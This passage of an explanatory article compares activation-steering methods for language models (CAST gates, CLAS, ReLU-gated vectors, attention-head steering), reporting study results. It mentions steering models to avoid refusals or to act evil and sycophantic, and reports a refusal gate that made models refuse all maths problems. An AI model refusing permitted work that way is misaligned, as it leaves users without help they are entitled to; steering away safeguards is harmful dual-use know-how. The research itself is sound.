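The number s measures how closely the stream aligns with a second vector c, the condition vector, which represents a type of prompt such as harmful requests. It is the cosine similarity between h and its projection onto c, which equals |c·h| / (‖c‖ ‖h‖). In practice, the method also applies tanh to the projection. At some layers the gate works better in reverse, opening when s is below θ. Once the gate opens, the steering vector stays on for the rest of the response.

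Lee and colleagues built the condition vector for harmful requests from 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories and the same number of harmless ones, taking the direction along which the activations varied most. They used a grid search to choose the layer, the threshold θ and whether the gate opens above or below it, but set m and the steered layers by hand. With the gate, models refused harmful requests and still answered most harmless ones. Several gates can share one refusal vector, so that a model refuses if a prompt involves either adult content or stereotypes.

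Later studies found that the gate often makes mistakes. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) applies CAST to toxic text, following the original guidelines. The best gates had F1 scores between 70% and 73% across three models. F1 combines the share of relevant prompts that the gate catches with the share of its activations that are correct, so if both are 70%, the gate misses three in ten relevant prompts and three in ten of its activations are false alarms. The thresholds were between 0.006 and 0.049, so the gate had to distinguish prompts by tiny differences in angle. In Gemma-2-2B it often stayed closed, so toxicity fell only slightly.

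*AlphaSteer* (2025) reports a worse failure, in which every model tested scored 0% on two sets of mathematics problems when CAST was set up to refuse harmful requests. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most of the problems fell on the harmful side of the threshold, so the model refused to solve them. Both studies propose competing methods, which creates an incentive to look for failures, but careless tuning is unlikely to explain a score of 0%.

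A gate could help with anti-steerable inputs by turning steering off for them. CAST's condition vector is built to detect a prompt's topic, though, and steering may still have the opposite of its intended effect on a prompt with the right topic.

### Computing the coefficient from the context

Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, published in April, replace the fixed coefficient with one that the model's own activations determine. Their method, CLAS, makes the edit

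h → h + (c·h + c₀) v

at every layer, where v has length 1. The vector c and the constant c₀ are learned separately for each layer. If c is zero, this reduces to a fixed coefficient of c₀. Otherwise the strength varies by token, and it can be negative.

A two-dimensional example shows how this helps with different starting points. Let v be (1, 0), c be (−1, 0) and c₀ be 4. The coefficient is then 4 minus the stream's first entry, which is 3 for the stream (1, 4), 0 for (4, 4) and −2 for (6, 2). Adding the coefficient times v gives all three streams a first entry of 4. Clamping a feature to a fixed value makes the same correction, but CLAS can also learn many other rules.

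Training uses 50 to 200 labelled prompts to find the direction v, and ten prompts with complete example responses to fit c and c₀. For example, ten programming problems that don't mention a language, each with a solution in C++, teach the model when to move towards C++. The rest of the model stays frozen, and training minimises the standard loss on the responses.

Hsu and colleagues compared CLAS with a fixed coefficient on 11 tasks, including translation, step-by-step reasoning and avoiding refusals, in four models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. CLAS did better for nearly every combination of task and model, and its average was higher in every model for all three methods of finding v. It also matched or beat a rank-1 LoRA trained on the same ten responses. In another test, CLAS used a single vector to make the sentiment more positive in one field of a structured output and more negative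 in another, which no fixed m can do.

The comparison doesn't isolate the value of context, because the fixed method uses one m for all layers, while CLAS also learns how strongly to steer each layer. Hsu and colleagues tested the method from *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, which uses a graded gate at each layer but one overall coefficient, and found it no better than a fixed m. They attribute this partly to the lack of a separate strength for each layer. So some of CLAS's advantage may come from its per-layer strengths rather than from context.

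CLAS can also overfit, since in Llama-3.1-8B it fits roughly 131,000 parameters to ten responses. Each task had only 50 test prompts, so the standard error of a single score can reach 7 percentage points, though the averages are more precise. On several tasks, CLAS could steer even along a random direction or through one neuron per layer, though usually less well. Successful steering with CLAS is therefore poor evidence that v represents the concept. Because c comes from examples, the coefficient may have the wrong sign on an unfamiliar input.

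### A strength that can fall to zero

Heyman and Vandeputte reached a similar edit in May 2026 by measuring, token by token, how an instruction to be sycophantic shifts a model's activations. The shift was strong at some tokens and almost absent at others. A fixed vector imitated this pattern so badly that, in the layer where it was applied, the steered model's activations were further from the prompted model's than the unsteered model's were. Later layers corrected part of the error.

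Their edit is

h → h + m ReLU(w·h + w₀) v

The gate switches the push off on some tokens, and m scales the push on the rest. Lowet and Kurzeja reused this gate for the input-dependent version of their constitutional adapters. Training learns w, w₀ and v together. The training data are up to 1,000 responses that the model wrote with an instruction, after a judging model has removed those that are incoherent or don't show the trait. During training, m equals the judge's score for the trait, from 0 to 1, so m = 1 corresponds to a response that shows the trait fully.

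For evil, sycophancy and hallucination, the gate improved single-layer steering over a fixed vector trained the same way. At equal coherence, it raised the average trait score from 79.3 to 91.1 in Llama-3.2-3B, from 89.0 to 98.8 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 71.6 to 83.3 in Qwen2.5-7B. When the vectors acted at all layers, both versions scored above 96 and the gate made almost no difference.

The gate mattered more for instructions about format, such as writing in a certain number of sections. The table shows the percentage of responses that followed the instruction, with the vectors trained on the standard loss, added at one layer and run at m = 1:

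| Model | No steering | Fixed vector | Vector with gate | Instruction in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 11.9 | 11.6 | 62.8 | 72.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10.6 | 10.7 | 54.9 | 66.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.8 | 19.0 | 62.7 | 61.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11.4 | 13.4 | 66.1 | 85.7 |

A format often depends on a few tokens, such as those that start a new section, so steering every token with equal strength works poorly. Fixed vectors scored much higher when applied at all layers (36.9% to 69.2%) than at one, so extra layers can partly make up for the lack of a gate that varies the strength by token.

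Steering could not reproduce the effects of some instructions. Five of the twelve instruction types have a variable part, such as the number of sections, and a single vector can't be used to request two sections rather than three. For several types, training barely reduced the difference between steered and prompted activations, which suggests that these instructions change the activations in more than one direction.

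The gate can learn to output zero on anti-steerable inputs, but unlike CLAS, it can't reverse the steering direction because of the ReLU.

### Steering three attention heads

The methods so far change how strongly a vector acts on each input. *Steering at the Source* (March 2026) instead changes where it acts. The idea is that the residual stream mixes information from every earlier layer, so a vector taken from it contains much that is unrelated to the trait. Taking the vector closer to where the trait arises should leave out some of that.

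An attention layer consists of several heads, which each gather information from earlier tokens separately and add their results together. The researchers first computed a difference of means at every layer and looked for the attention layer after which the persona's direction stopped changing. This was usually layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B. Within that layer, they scored each head i by

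s_i = u_i · u

where u is the difference of means for the layer's whole attention output and u_i is the part that comes from head i. The u_i add up to u, so the scores add up to ‖u‖², and s_i / ‖u‖² is the head's share of the persona vector. The same three heads had high scores for all six personas, which included sycophancy, evil and humour. Steering then adds m times each head's own difference of means to its output and leaves the other heads alone.

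Finding the heads takes only ordinary runs of the model, without gradient descent. Steering them produced the personas with clearly less loss of coherence than steering the residual stream did. The researchers used a model to judge coherence because standard tests didn't detect the loss. In Qwen, MMLU accuracy changed by no more than half a point for five of the six personas, even at coefficients where the text was already incoherent.

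If noise in the vector makes some inputs anti-steerable, this method might help them too, but the experiments compare average trait and coherence scores and don't measure how many inputs are anti-steerable. The method still steers every input with the same strength and sign. The heads were also identified for personas, and a behaviour that depends on facts or calculations may not be concentrated in a few heads.

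### How much the user still has to set

The methods differ in whether they can weaken or reverse the push on a particular input, and in what they leave to the user:

| Method | Strength on one input | Can the sign vary between inputs? | What the user sets after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector | m | No | m |
| CAST | m or 0 | No | m and the gate's threshold |
| CLAS | c·h + c₀ | Yes | Nothing |
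| ReLU gate | m ReLU(w·h + w₀) | No | m |
| Three heads | m, at those heads only | No | m |

CLAS removes the need to search for m, but it also removes the user's control over steering strength. Multiplying the learned coefficient by m could restore that control, with m = 1 as the trained strength. Other values of m would then need testing, as they do with an adapter.

With the ReLU gate, the user still has one number to set, m, but its meaning is clearer than with a fixed vector because the gate sets how the push is divided among tokens and m scales the whole pattern. The user still has to tune m, as Heyman and Vandeputte did in the persona experiments. If the gate opens on an anti-steerable input, a larger m still pushes that input further in the wrong direction.
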